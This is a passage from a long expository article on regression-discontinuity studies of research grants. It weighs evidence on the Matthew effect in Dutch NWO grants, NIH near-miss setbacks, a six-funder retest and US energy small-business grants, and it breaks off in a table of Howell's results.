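The studies of NIH grants left it unclear whether winning a grant changes a scientist's later career. Clearer evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the national research council, NWO, awards three personal grants: the Veni for recent PhD graduates, the Vidi for mid-career researchers, and the Vici for more senior researchers. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared researchers who narrowly won a Veni with those who narrowly missed one, and counted the grants and professorships each group later received.

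The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to lead to later success. The American sociologist Robert Merton described it in 1968 and took the name from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have much receive more. Scientists who succeed early tend to keep succeeding, but selection bias could also explain this. Comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff can separate the two explanations.

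### Lining up the competitions

Each research field has its own Veni competition. Gerritsen, Plug and van der Wiel explain in *Up or out?* (2013) that a committee of academics first rejects more than half of the proposals without scoring them. Outside referees assess the rest, the applicants reply, and the strongest candidates present their plans to the committee, which then scores and ranks the proposals. NWO funds proposals from the top of the ranking down until the year's money runs out.

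Researchers submitted just over 4,000 Veni proposals between 2002 and 2008, according to the University of Amsterdam, where Bol works. To combine the competitions, Bol and colleagues numbered applicants by how many places they ranked above or below each competition's cutoff. The lowest-ranked winner is at +1, the winner ranked just above is at +2, and the highest-ranked loser is at −1. They grouped these places in pairs, so the near misses are the applicants at −1 and −2, and the narrow winners are those at +1 and +2.

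Counting places above or below the funding cutoff makes it possible to compare applicants across committees that use marks differently, as those in physics and history may. But one place doesn't represent a fixed difference in quality. In a small competition, the second-best rejected applicant may be well behind the lowest-ranked winner. This would distort the comparison if later success rose steeply with rank.

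Bol and colleagues describe a hard cutoff, with every winner scoring above every loser. Gerritsen and colleagues, who studied all three grants, found a few exceptions: among 3,826 applications, 27 won with scores below the cutoff and 64 lost with scores above it. Leaving these out did not change their results. They also found that at a given score, women and researchers based in the Netherlands were more likely to win. Having more Netherlands-based researchers among the winners could inflate the Veni's estimated effect, since they may be more likely to seek Dutch grants later.

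### The gap in later funding

The counts behind the comparison come from Ruesink and Non (2019), *Geen bewijs voor selectiebias bij Vidi-toekenning na correctie voor zelfselectie* ("No evidence of selection bias in Vidi awards after correcting for self-selection"). The table gives their totals by pairs of places.

| Place in the Veni ranking | Veni applicants | Later applied for a Vidi | Won a Vidi | Winners as share of all | Winners as share of those who applied |
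|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 and −5 | 137 | 43 (31%) | 17 | 12% | 40% |
| −4 and −3 | 203 | 79 (39%) | 22 | 11% | 28% |
| −2 and −1 (near misses) | 249 | 99 (40%) | 25 | 10% | 25% |
| +1 and +2 (narrow wins) | 241 | 143 (59%) | 61 | 25% | 43% |
| +3 and +4 | 239 | 147 (62%) | 53 | 22% | 36% |
| +5 and +6 | 186 | 128 (69%) | 50 | 27% | 39% |

Narrow wins were about two and a half times as likely as near misses to win a Vidi. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9 to 22 points calculated from these counts. On each side of the cutoff, the share who won a Vidi hardly changes with rank. The small difference in rank between narrow wins and near misses is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and unequal distances between places are less of a concern.

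To measure the effect on later funding, Bol and colleagues added up awards from the Vidi, the Vici and two European Research Council grants, worth up to €2 million each. They did not count the Veni itself, worth €250,000. Four years after the Veni decision, narrow winners had received an average of €40,000 more than near misses. After eight years the gap was about €180,000, and narrow winners had received more than twice as much as near misses. Their individual awards were no larger, so the gap came from winning more often.

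The article gives a significance test for the €180,000 gap (p < 0.01) but no confidence interval. As a rough guide to the uncertainty, if every Vidi paid its maximum of €800,000, a 15-percentage-point difference in the chance of winning one would be worth about €120,000 per applicant, with a confidence interval from €70,000 to €175,000. The other grants add to both the gap and the uncertainty.

In 2018, 10 to 16 years after the competitions, 28 per cent of narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19 per cent of near misses. The claim that a Veni raises the chance of a professorship by about half is based on this difference. If the groups were the same size as in the table, the confidence interval for the 9-point difference runs from about 1.5 to 16.5 points, so a Veni could raise the chance only slightly or nearly double it.

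Gerritsen and colleagues found effects in the same direction, though they pooled the three grants. Six years after applying, winners were 6 points more likely to work in academia, 7 points more likely to be full professors and 5 points more likely to have won another grant in the scheme. The last figure is much lower than 15 points, probably in part because six years is a short time to progress from one grant to the next. Winners earned no more than losers and were 10 points less likely to have a permanent contract. Gerritsen and colleagues suggest that winners put off looking for a permanent job because they had a few years of secure money.

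### Better work, a better reputation or more applications

Bol and colleagues tested whether Veni winners went on to win more grants because the money had paid for better research. They compared applicants' publications, citations and h-index before and after the Veni decision. (A researcher with an h-index of 10 has ten papers with at least ten citations each.) Higher-ranked applicants had somewhat stronger records, but the pattern was the same before and after the decision, and none of the measures jumped at the cutoff.

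This is evidence against a large improvement in output, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. With about 245 people in each group, the comparison would probably detect only a difference of at least a quarter of a standard deviation. Jacob and Lefgren's estimate for NIH fellowships was about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the Dutch comparison could easily have missed an effect of that size.

Another possibility is that reviewers treat a Veni as a sign of quality. Among Vidi applicants, 43 per cent of those who had narrowly won a Veni succeeded, compared with 25 per cent of those who had narrowly missed one, even though narrow winners and near misses overall had similar measured records. But Bol and colleagues acknowledge that the Veni may also have given winners the time and resources to write a better proposal. Funding records do not allow a direct test, which would require showing reviewers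 the same application with and without a Veni on the CV.

The evidence that near misses give up is more direct, since the records show who applied. Only 40 per cent of the near misses later applied for a Vidi, compared with 59 per cent of the narrow wins. Bol and colleagues found that emigration and departures from academia did not explain the difference, so many near misses were still working as academics in the Netherlands and chose not to compete. NWO did not tell applicants their rank, so the near misses could not know how close they had come.

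### The dispute over who applies

Ruesink and Non, economists at the Dutch government's economic research bureau, wanted to know how much of the gap came from reviewers' decisions. Reviewers can favour or disfavour only people who apply, so Ruesink and Non repeated the analysis using only Vidi applicants. The jump at the cutoff was still visible, but success rates now varied elsewhere in the ranking too. Of the applicants from places −6 and −5, 40 per cent won a Vidi, about the same share as among the narrow winners. Ruesink and Non saw no plausible reason for this and took it as a sign that the cutoff method does not work for this smaller group.

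They concluded that the data could not establish whether committees favour earlier winners, but they also called applicants' own choices the most important, and perhaps the only, cause of the Matthew effect in Vidi grants. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. If near misses won fewer grants only because they applied less often, those who did apply should have done as well as the narrow winners who applied, apart from chance and any difference in who chose to apply. The two groups differed by 17 points (95 per cent interval 6 to 29). The erratic results at other ranks are a reason to distrust that figure, but they do not show that the true difference is zero.

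*Winnaarseffect bij NWO niet alleen verklaard door aanvragen* ("Winner's effect at NWO not explained by applying alone"; Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2019) argues that restricting the analysis to people who later applied introduces collider bias. Veni winners, it suggests, may apply for a Vidi even with a mediocre idea or a weak CV, while losers apply mainly when their idea or CV is strong. If so, the losers in the restricted comparison are better than the winners, and the 17-point difference understates the advantage of having a Veni.

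The counts show how much depends on this argument. Of every 100 narrow winners, about 59 applied for a Vidi and 25 won one. Of every 100 near misses, 40 applied and 10 won. If winning a Veni discourages nobody from applying, the 59 consist of 40 who would have applied anyway and 19 who applied only because they had won. If none of those 19 succeeded, the other 40 won all 25 grants, a success rate of more than 60 per cent. If all 19 succeeded, the other 40 won only 6, or 15 per cent. The rate for near misses was 25 per cent, so the Veni could have greatly improved the chances of people who would have applied anyway, or reduced them.

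The choice between these possibilities depends on how good the 19 were. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt assume they were weaker than the rest, which seems more natural and might explain the odd result at places −6 and −5. People there were the least likely to apply (31 per cent), so those who did may have been unusually strong. But only 43 of them applied, and chance could also explain their success. The assumption would be wrong if the strongest near misses were the ones who stopped applying, for example because they had good alternatives.

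The reply also argues, more simply, that applying more often explains only a minority of the effect, because winning a Veni raised the chance of applying for a Vidi by about 50 per cent but the chance of getting one by 100 to 150 per cent. The exact share depends on which group's application rate is changed. If near misses had applied as often as narrow wins and still succeeded a quarter of the time, 15 per cent would have won a Vidi instead of 10, which closes a third of the gap. If narrow wins had applied as rarely as near misses, 17 per cent would have won instead of 25, which removes slightly more than half of it. Applying less often is therefore a substantial cause of the gap, but it is unlikely to be the only one.

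The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Ruesink and Non suggest telling rejected applicants where they ranked, an idea from the original study, or drawing lots among middling proposals so that losers take rejection less personally. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt warn in their reply that encouraging applicants is not enough, and ask NWO to stop using earlier grants as a measure of an applicant's quality.

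### Why a grant can attract money without improving research

A reviewer who sees a Veni on a CV usually doesn't know how narrowly the applicant won it. Suppose proposals need 70 points to win, and that winners average 80 points and losers 55. A later reviewer who knows only the result would reasonably guess that a winner is 25 points better than a loser. That is a fair guess for most pairs of applicants, but when one scored 71 and the other 69, it is badly wrong, and the grant makes a trivial difference look large. Rejected applicants can make the same mistake about themselves if they don't know their rank, because someone who scored 69 has no way of knowing that they didn't score 55.

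A grant can also make it easier to apply for the next one. Ruesink and Non mention the suggestion that Veni winners teach less, which would leave them more time to write proposals. All of these routes could lead to further grants even if the winner's research were no better.

Later funding is therefore a poor measure of what a grant did for research. If the number of Vidi grants is fixed, each extra one that goes to a narrow winner leaves one fewer for other researchers. The same is largely true of professorships. An evaluator who reports that former fellows raised twice as much money as narrowly rejected applicants has shown that the fellowship helped them, but the total amount of research may be unchanged.

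### Technology grants in the Netherlands

Other cutoff studies have looked at research output directly. Lanser and van Dalen (2013), in *The effects of research grants on scientific productivity and utilisation*, studied 1,572 applications to the Dutch Technology Foundation, which funds applied science. Ten to twelve jurors with varied backgrounds independently marked each proposal in writing for scientific quality and usefulness. The study set each jury's cutoff halfway between the last funded score and the first unfunded one. It used a fuzzy design, mainly because some applicants revised a rejected proposal and won funding later.

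The foundation had an open programme for any technical field and thematic calls on chosen subjects. In the open programme, a grant added an estimated 0.8 papers over four years, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.6 to 3.1. In the thematic calls, it added an estimated 6.1 papers, with an interval from 0.9 to 11.3. About one of these additional papers had a co-author from industry. Lanser and van Dalen found no robust effect on citations in either programme.

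They suggest that the foundation may have chosen its themes well, but the difference between the two programmes' estimates is 5.3 papers with a standard error of about 2.9, so it could be due to chance. The thematic result also rests on only 219 applications, and it rises to 16.8 papers when the sample is limited to scores within one point of the cutoff. Unsuccessful applicants to these calls published 15.6 papers on average, so the larger estimate would require a grant averaging about €400,000 to have doubled a researcher's output.

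Ploeg and Zuijdam (2016), in *STW Evaluatie*, repeated and extended the study with applications from 1996 to 2011. They concluded that grants from both programmes raised the number of papers during the fifth to eighth years after the award, by roughly 3 to 5 in the open programme and 5 to 9 in the thematic calls. They again found no effect on citation scores. The ranges come from following the same researchers over time, which cannot remove the bias if winners' output was already growing faster, and Ploeg and Zuijdam say the estimates are probably too high.

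Their cutoff analysis has a different problem, because it left out everyone who had won more than one grant from the foundation. They did this to separate the effects of different grants, but if one grant helps a researcher win another, it removes some of the people whom the first grant helped most. However, they found only limited and inconsistent evidence that an open-programme grant led to other NWO grants.

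### Chile, Norway and Britain

Benavente and colleagues (2012) used a funding cutoff to study Chile's national research fund, and their result was similar to that of the Dutch technology studies. According to *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines* (Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani, 2023), they found that funding increased the quantity of publications but not their quality.

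Adda and colleagues found much larger effects in Norway. They used a fuzzy design on 13,474 applications to the country's research council and counted publications in the second to fourth years after each application. A grant added 5.1 articles, compared with an average of 9.1 for unfunded applications. Total publications weighted by citations rose by 303 on a base of 179, which is too large an increase to come only from publishing more articles of the same quality.

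The difference may be due to less displacement in Norway, where the council is the main funder in every field. But the Norwegian cutoffs are less certain. Adda and colleagues did not know which panel had judged each application, so they estimated a cutoff for each programme and year from the grades of the funded proposals. Errors in these estimates would blur the comparison, although the chance of funding still jumped at the estimated cutoffs.

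Research on other early-career grants gives the Veni result mixed support. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that, among applicants in the United Kingdom, winners later raised more research income than losers but did not differ overall in other academic outputs, which is close to the Dutch pattern. Women who won, however, gained more citations and influence than women who lost. In *Getting off to a flying start?*, Non, van Honk and colleagues (2022) found that another NWO grant, for early-career researchers who work abroad, had no significant effect on publications, citations or the chance of leaving academia.

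## Whether a narrow rejection improves later work

Near misses for the Dutch Veni grant won fewer later grants than narrow winners, partly because they applied less often. In the United States, however, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared junior applicants on either side of the NIH payline and reported that near misses who stayed in the NIH system went on to write more highly cited papers than narrow winners did. This suggests that a rejection can make a scientist better, but the comparison covers only people who stayed, and a rejection affects who stays.

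### Junior scientists at the NIH payline

Wang and colleagues used applications from 1990 to 2005 for the R01, NIH's standard research grant, which was worth an average of $1.3 million over five years. They counted scientists as junior if their first NIH application was no more than three years old. They kept the junior scientists who scored within five points of the cutoff, on a scale from 100 to 500, which left 623 near misses and 561 narrow wins. They then followed both groups' publications for ten years.

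Since paylines varied, Wang and colleagues had to infer the cutoffs. According to a preprint of the study, they set a cutoff for each study section (the committee that scored the applications) in each year at the third worst score that won funding. A weakness of this method is that the cutoffs also depend on which applications officials funded out of order, whereas Jacob and Lefgren's reconstructed cutoffs depended only on how many applications won. However, using the second worst funded score gave similar results.

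Wang and colleagues compared the two groups on 11 traits before the decision, including gender, earlier papers, earlier R01 applications and the number of R01s held by the applicant's institution, and found no significant difference in any of them. They also tested for bunching of scores at the cutoff and found no significant break.

### Fewer stayed, and those who stayed were cited more

Wang and colleagues counted scientists as active if they later applied for or received an NIH grant. One year after the decision, the share still active was 11.2 percentage points lower among near misses than among narrow wins. The gap was 11.8 points in the seventh year and narrowed after that. Using a regression discontinuity, they estimated that a near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system within ten years by 12.6 points. This result covers everyone in both groups, so selective survival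 cannot distort it. However, some of those who disappeared may have continued their research with other funding.

The active members of the two groups published similar numbers of papers over the ten years, but the near misses' papers had more influence. Wang and colleagues defined a hit paper as one in the top 5 per cent for citations among papers from the same field and year. The table gives the main comparisons. Citations are counted over the five years after publication.

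| Outcome among those still active | Near misses | Narrow wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hit papers as share of papers, years 1 to 5 | 16.1% | 13.3% |
| Citations per paper, years 1 to 5 | 32.3 | 27.0 |
| Citations per paper, years 6 to 10 | 32.3 | 28.8 |
| Share of papers reporting a clinical trial, years 1 to 10 | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Share of papers cited by a clinical trial, years 1 to 10 | 34% | 28.4% |

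These gaps all have p-values below 0.001, but the tests treat every paper as a separate observation. Papers by the same author tend to resemble one another, and the study had fewer than 1,200 authors, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values imply. Counting hit papers per person avoids this problem. By that measure, Wang and colleagues found that near misses had about two more hit papers each over ten years (19 per cent more), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.107).

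The gain among those who stayed also has to be weighed against the loss of those who left. Suppose 80 of every 100 narrow wins stay active and write 10 hit papers each, for a total of 800. If 68 of every 100 near misses stay and write 12 each, their total is 816. Unless the people who leave write many hit papers, the two groups produce about the same number. In this example, a funder that rejected more people because of the published result would gain almost nothing, and 12 more of every 100 scientists would leave the NIH system. Wang and colleagues warn against deliberately putting obstacles in the way of junior scientists.

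For many near misses, the rejection probably delayed NIH funding. In the first five years, they received on average only $0.29 million less from NIH than narrow wins, although the grant they had missed was worth $1.3 million. In the next five years, the two groups received similar amounts. This fits Jacob and Lefgren's finding that many unsuccessful R01 applicants revised their proposals and won later. Near misses did not make up the difference outside NIH. They received less than narrow wins from the National Science Foundation in the first five years, and no more than narrow wins from other funders.

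### Whether only the stronger near misses stayed

Rejection may have driven out the weaker near misses, while equally weak narrow winners stayed in the system because they had an R01. The remaining near misses would then have better records on average even if rejection had improved nobody's work. Wang and colleagues call this the screening hypothesis, and they offer three answers to the concern that the groups were not comparable.

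They first ran a regression that used the side of the cutoff as an instrument for funding, as Jacob and Lefgren had done, and controlled for the year, the institute and the applicant's earlier papers. Among those who stayed, a near miss raised the chance that a paper would be a hit by 6.1 percentage points (p = 0.041) and added 9.7 citations per paper (p = 0.046). The first p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from just above zero to about 12 points, so the effect on hits could be very small or large enough to nearly double the narrow wins' hit rate.

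This regression accounts for hidden differences between the people who applied, but not for selective survival. Whether the original 1,184 applicants landed just above or just below the cutoff was close to chance. But that result influenced who stayed, so among those who stayed, the side they landed on is no longer close to chance.

Wang and colleagues' second answer was to match near misses with narrow wins who were similar in gender, ethnicity, institution, earlier R01 applications and recent hit papers. They matched 475 near misses and 453 narrow wins. Over ten years, the hit rate was 16.4 per cent for the matched near misses and 14.0 per cent for the matched narrow wins. They also found that the near misses who stayed had similar earlier records to the narrow wins who stayed. In both groups, the scientists who left had weaker records than those who stayed.

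These comparisons make it unlikely that earlier achievement explains the gap. But events after the funding decision may also affect whether a scientist continues. Suppose two near misses have identical records, and one then gets an exciting result while the other's experiments fail. The first has good reason to apply again and will probably be cited more, so the near misses who stay will look better than average. Matching applicants on traits from before the funding decision cannot correct for this.

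For their third and more demanding answer, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners until the same share of each group remained, starting with those who had the fewest hit papers and, among those, the most papers overall. This deliberately raised the hit rate of the remaining narrow winners. The near misses still had a higher hit rate and more citations per paper, and the regression gave similar results. The near misses also had more hit papers per person, but that difference was not significant.

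### The search for a mechanism

Wang and colleagues also looked for changes in behaviour that could explain the gap. Near misses were no more likely than narrow wins to publish unusually novel papers, work with more prominent co-authors or change the direction of their research. About 40 per cent moved to another institution within ten years, compared with 42 per cent of narrow wins. There was weak evidence that near misses turned to popular topics, but accounting for that did not reduce the gap.

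Winning may also have made the narrow winners worse, for example by tying them to the project they had proposed. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared the near misses with clear winners, who had beaten the cutoff by 10 to 20 points. In the three years before the decision, clear winners had published an average of 2.3 hit papers each, while near misses had published 1.7. In the ten years after the decision, the two groups performed similarly once the team removed the weakest clear winners. This makes a decline among narrow winners a less likely explanation, but the result still depends on comparing people who stayed.

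Wang and colleagues suggest that extra effort or determination after a setback may account for the rest, although they could not measure either from their records. In the abstract of the published article, they write that an early setback "appears to cause" an improvement, but in the main text they say the regression helps establish a causal link. Dashun Wang, a co-author, was more confident still in WTTW News' *The ‘Failure Boost’* (2019), where he said the difference was certainly "causally attributable to that near-miss event itself" and that only the process behind it was unknown.

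### A retest at six funders

In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) tested both the Dutch and the American findings on a single dataset of 109,624 applications to 14 programmes at six funders. Three of the funders are Canadian: the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC) and Michael Smith Health Research BC. The others are the Luxembourg National Research Fund (FNR), the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) and the Wellcome Trust in the United Kingdom. The project came from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which works with funders to study research funding.

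Most of these programmes have no hard cutoff. Reviewers score the applications, but a panel usually discusses them before the funder decides, and the panel may prefer an application with a slightly lower score. In Luxembourg's ATTRACT programme, for example, the panel decides whether to recommend each proposal but doesn't rank them.

Traag and colleagues therefore estimated where the cutoff would have been. They fitted a curve for the chance of funding at each score and found the score at which an application became more likely to be funded than rejected. They then took the five funded and the five rejected applications with scores closest to that cutoff. Across all the competitions, this gave them 1,699 early-career applicants.

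Suppose the estimated line is at 3.8, and the panel funds an application that scored 3.7 while rejecting one that scored 3.9. The first counts as a narrow win and the second as a near miss, even though their scores put them on the opposite sides of the line. The groups therefore reflect the panel's decisions as well as the scores. A standard fuzzy design avoids this problem. If panels could recognise the better of two applicants with similar scores, some of that difference would appear in the retest as an effect of the grant.

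Traag and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs stronger assumptions than an exact cutoff does. They point to research showing that reviewers often disagree, which suggests that decisions near the line are close to random. The narrow winners and near misses were also similar in year of birth, year of PhD and number of earlier papers. Their earlier papers had similar citation rates too, but this check is less informative because the database counted citations up to the day of collection, including those made after the funding decision.

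### A small advantage in later funding

The retest found a much smaller effect on later funding than the Dutch study had. The table shows the share of early-career applicants who later won a grant from the same funder for more established researchers.

| Applicants | Funded first time | Rejected first time |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all funders | 26% | 15% |
| Near the line, all funders | 20% | 18% |
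| Near the line, FNR (Luxembourg) | 46% | 14% |
| Near the line, FWF (Austria) | 19% | 15% |
| Near the line, CIHR (Canada) | 38% | 50% |

Among all applicants, early winners were 11 percentage points more likely to receive later funding. Near the funding line, the advantage was about 3 points, so roughly three quarters of the overall gap reflected differences between winners and losers. Traag and colleagues estimated a probability of 0.087 that the true difference near the line was zero or negative. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −1 to 6 points. That range is compatible with no effect and is well below the 15-point gap between narrow winners and near misses for the Veni.

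The results behind the pooled figure also differed widely between funders. Luxembourg had by far the largest gap, and Traag and colleagues suggest that its practice of encouraging applicants to apply again may be partly responsible. At CIHR, near misses did better than narrow wins, though the difference could be due to chance. In its public announcement, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, RoRI claims that the effect appeared across all funders and countries. This claim is too strong, because the comparison near the line gave clear support in only one country. Among all Austrian applicants, those who had lost the first time were more likely to win later.

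The data may also overstate the effect, because Traag and colleagues followed applicants only within the same funder. If a rejected Austrian researcher moved to Germany and won a grant there, their data would show no later funding for that person. Near misses may be more likely to leave this way.

### A model of quality that nobody can observe

Traag and colleagues also wanted to know whether early funding helped applicants far from the cutoff. They built a Bayesian model, which starts with assumptions about unknown quantities and updates them using data. The main unknown is each applicant's quality, which can't be observed directly. They estimated a range of plausible values for it from two imperfect signals, the applicant's review scores and the citation rates of their papers.

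In the model, applicants of higher quality tend to get higher scores and more citations, and to apply at a different rate. Funding decisions depend on the scores, with adjustments for the applicant's field and institution. An earlier grant can change how soon someone applies again, how well reviewers score the next application and how often other researchers cite their later papers. The model estimates these effects for people of the same inferred quality, so it can use all 109,624 applications.

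An applicant of average inferred quality had a 36 per cent chance of applying again within five years after a win and a 29 per cent chance after a rejection. Traag and colleagues also found this difference under other assumptions and at every funder they modelled separately except Health Research BC, where it was close to zero. They did not model the Wellcome Trust separately because too many of its review scores were missing.

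An earlier grant did not consistently improve later review scores. The main estimate was slightly negative, and the sign varied with the funder and the assumptions. Traag and colleagues conclude that early winners receive more funding later mainly because they apply more often. This supports the Dutch economists who had stressed applicants' own choices. It does not settle the dispute over the Veni, because the Dutch research council was not among the six funders.

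### Why selective reapplication can imitate improvement

Traag and colleagues also repeated the comparison of citations. They divided each paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year, so a rate of 2 means twice the average. Among applicants near the line who applied again five years later, near misses averaged 6.35 in the years between the two applications, while narrow wins averaged 3.90. Wang and colleagues had also found a gap in favor of near misses, but a smaller one.

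Traag and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups near the line when they included all the papers published after the first decision, whether or not the applicants applied again. They therefore suspect that the difference among reapplicants reflects collider bias, a false association that arises when researchers study only people selected on something that both the treatment and the outcome influence. In this case, people were selected for reapplying, which rejection makes less likely and having well-cited papers may make more likely.

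For example, suppose there are 100 near misses and 100 narrow wins, and the decision has no effect on anyone's research. In each group, 30 people do strong work with a citation rate of 3 and the other 70 do ordinary work with a rate of 1, so both groups average 1.6.

Now suppose that narrow winners feel encouraged, and 40 per cent of them apply again whether their work is strong or ordinary. Near misses are more cautious, and 21 of the 30 with strong work apply again, but only 9 of the 70 with ordinary work do.

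| | Near misses | Narrow wins |
|---|---|---|
| Average citation rate, all 100 people | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| People who apply again | 21 strong, 9 ordinary | 12 strong, 28 ordinary |
| Average rate among those who apply again | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| People left after removing 10 weak narrow winners | 21 strong, 9 ordinary | 12 strong, 18 ordinary |
| Average rate after the removal | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Among those who apply again, near misses have a citation rate 50 per cent higher than narrow winners, even though rejection has improved nobody's work. The last two rows apply Wang and colleagues' removal procedure. Dropping 10 narrow winners with ordinary work leaves 30 people in each group, but most of the false gap remains, because only 12 of the narrow winners who applied again did strong work. The procedure cannot add the other 18 who did strong work but did not apply again.

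The procedure works if everyone who would apply again after a rejection would also apply again after a win. In the example, the 40 narrow winners who apply again would then include 21 people with strong work and 9 with ordinary work, matching the near misses, plus 10 others. Removing the 10 weakest would leave an average of at least 2.4, and the near misses would no longer appear ahead.

The condition is more plausible in the American study than in the retest. Wang and colleagues counted people as active if they applied for or received any later NIH grant, so the condition would fail only for scientists who would leave the NIH system for good after winning but stay after losing. There are probably few of them. Traag and colleagues counted only applications made exactly five years after the first one, and a researcher who won the first grant could easily skip that year because the grant still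 had money left.

Traag and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simulation in which funding had no effect. Funded applicants applied again at random, while rejected applicants applied again only if they had the highest citation rates. Among those who applied again, the simulated near misses looked better than the narrow winners, much as in the real data. The simulation shows that collider bias could produce the result, but not that it did. The funders shared only totals and averages for each applicant, so Traag and colleagues could not check whether a run of well-cited papers came before the decision to apply again.

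The lack of a difference among all applicants near the line also does not rule out a small benefit. Suppose that 30 per cent of near misses apply again, and that rejection raises their citation rate by a fifth and has no effect on anyone else. The average for all near misses would then rise by only 6 per cent. A comparison of 1,699 people would probably detect only a difference of about 14 per cent or more, assuming that individual rates have a standard deviation as large as their average.

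### One funder and one period

Even before any correction for selection, the gap in the retest was statistically significant near the funding line only at Austria's FWF. It was in the same direction at CIHR and in Luxembourg, and in the opposite direction at the other two Canadian funders, but chance could explain the differences at all four. The comparison could not include the Wellcome Trust, because none of its applicants near the line had applied again for later-career funding.

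In the reviews that eLife published with *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, one referee argued that the setback result seemed to come from only one of the six funders. The referee thought that the paper's description of the effect as one that "replicates, but is not robust" might hide this from readers. The criticism is fair, because a pooled average that depends on one funder is weak evidence that rejection improves scientists' work in general.

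The results also depend on the length of the follow-up. Traag and colleagues found no setback effect at any funder in applications made ten years after the first, whereas Wang and colleagues had found higher citation rates for narrowly rejected applicants in both the first five years and the next five. A referee of Traag and colleagues' paper asked for the full ten-year results and a better reason for preferring five years. The referee also suggested another explanation for the five-year gap. Many early-career grants require a new line of research, so winners may need time to build it up before other scientists start to cite them. As of 22 August 2026, eLife listed Traag and colleagues' paper as not revised.

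The Bayesian model does not settle the matter either, because its result depends on how closely citations are assumed to follow quality, and the data do not show which assumption is right. In the main version, early funding raised later citation rates, which is the opposite of a benefit from rejection. But the estimate turned negative when Traag and colleagues assumed that citations follow quality more closely. This is probably because the model has to divide the funded group's higher citation rate between their quality and their grants. The more closely citations are assumed to follow quality, the more of the difference the model attributes to quality. That amount can exceed the whole difference, which makes the estimated effect of the grants negative.

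The retest does not directly overturn the American result, because its six funders do not include NIH and it measured average citation rates instead of hit papers. But it makes a general benefit from rejection much less likely. The evidence that near misses are less likely to continue is stronger, because both studies measured this among all applicants, although the retest's figure is an estimate from its model.

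Traag and colleagues therefore advise funders to help promising near misses apply again, for example by telling them how close they came or giving them a small grant while they revise the proposal. CIHR already offers such bridge grants to highly ranked applicants who miss out. Traag and colleagues suggest that these grants may be one reason why CIHR's narrow winners had no advantage in later funding, but they did not test this.

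## Combining many small competitions: US energy grants and Start-Up Chile

Many programmes choose only a handful of people or companies in each round. Suppose a round has one winner and one near miss, and the outcome is whether each later finds an investor. The difference between them can only be −1, 0 or 1, so a single round provides almost no evidence of the award's effect. Averaging the difference over several hundred rounds can give a useful estimate. Two studies of young companies pooled small competitions in this way, and one also tried to separate the effect of money from that of training.

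### One or two winners at a time

Eleven US agencies must spend a fixed share of their research budgets on small companies through a programme called Small Business Innovation Research. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, examined the Department of Energy's grants under this programme. A company first applies for a grant, worth up to $150,000 in 2013, to test over about nine months whether its idea works. Winners can then apply for a second grant, worth up to $1 million in 2013, for a larger demonstration. The limits have since risen to $305,000 and $2 million, according to Issues in Science and Technology (2026).

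Each competition covers a narrow subject, such as solar-powered desalination. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an earlier draft of the study, describes how the department chooses. Three outside experts review each application, and a programme official then ranks the applicants. The official doesn't know where the cutoff will fall, because a separate office receives the list and decides how many to fund. The department never publishes the ranks or the names of the losers. Howell could use them only because she worked for the department as an unpaid employee.

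The department had kept ranks since 1995. Howell analysed 5,021 applications for the first grant from 428 competitions up to 2013, excluding companies that had already won one from the same offices. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 winners.

### From scores to places

Howell lined up the competitions by counting how many places each applicant ranked above or below the cutoff, as Bol and colleagues later did for the Dutch Veni grant. This method would make applicants comparable across rounds even if a fellowship changed its scoring scale and the number of people it admitted every time.

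| Round | Scale | Admitted | Last person admitted (+1) | First person rejected (−1) | Difference in later papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0 to 100 | 4 | Score 78, 5 papers | Score 77, 3 papers | 2 |
| Summer | 1 to 5 | 2 | Score 4.1, 9 papers | Score 3.9, 8 papers | 1 |
| Autumn | 0 to 10 | 3 | Score 8.1, 2 papers | Score 6.0, 2 papers | 0 |

Scores of 78 and 4.1 both belong to the last person admitted in their respective competitions, although the scores themselves are not comparable. The pooled estimate is the average of the three differences, which is one paper.

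The researcher has to compare winners with losers from the same round. Applicants in the summer round publish far more than the others, perhaps because they work in a faster field. Suppose the researcher also includes the other person admitted that summer, who wrote 9 papers. The four winners now average 6.25 papers and the three losers 4.33, so the raw gap nearly doubles to 1.9 papers. This happens only because the summer round supplies two of the four winners and one of the three losers. Within the summer round, winners are still one paper ahead, and the average gap over the three rounds is still one paper.

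With hundreds of competitions, a regression like Jacob and Lefgren's does the same job:

later outcome = τ × grant + curve in the centred rank + earlier record + competition's own level + error

Here τ is the effect of winning. The new term, the competition's own level, is a separate constant for each competition. It accounts for everything that applicants in the same competition share, including the year, the technology and the state of the market.

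### A large effect from the small grant

The table combines results from Howell's 2014 draft and her 2019 report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*.

| Outcome | First grant (up to $150,000) | Second grant (up to $1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Later raised venture capital | Rose from 10% to 19% | No clear effect |
| Patents, weighted by citations | Rose by about 250%, on an average of 12 | About doubled, on an average of 20 |
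| Ever earned revenue | Rose from 52% to 63% | No clear effect |
| Growth in revenue | 15% higher | No clear effect |

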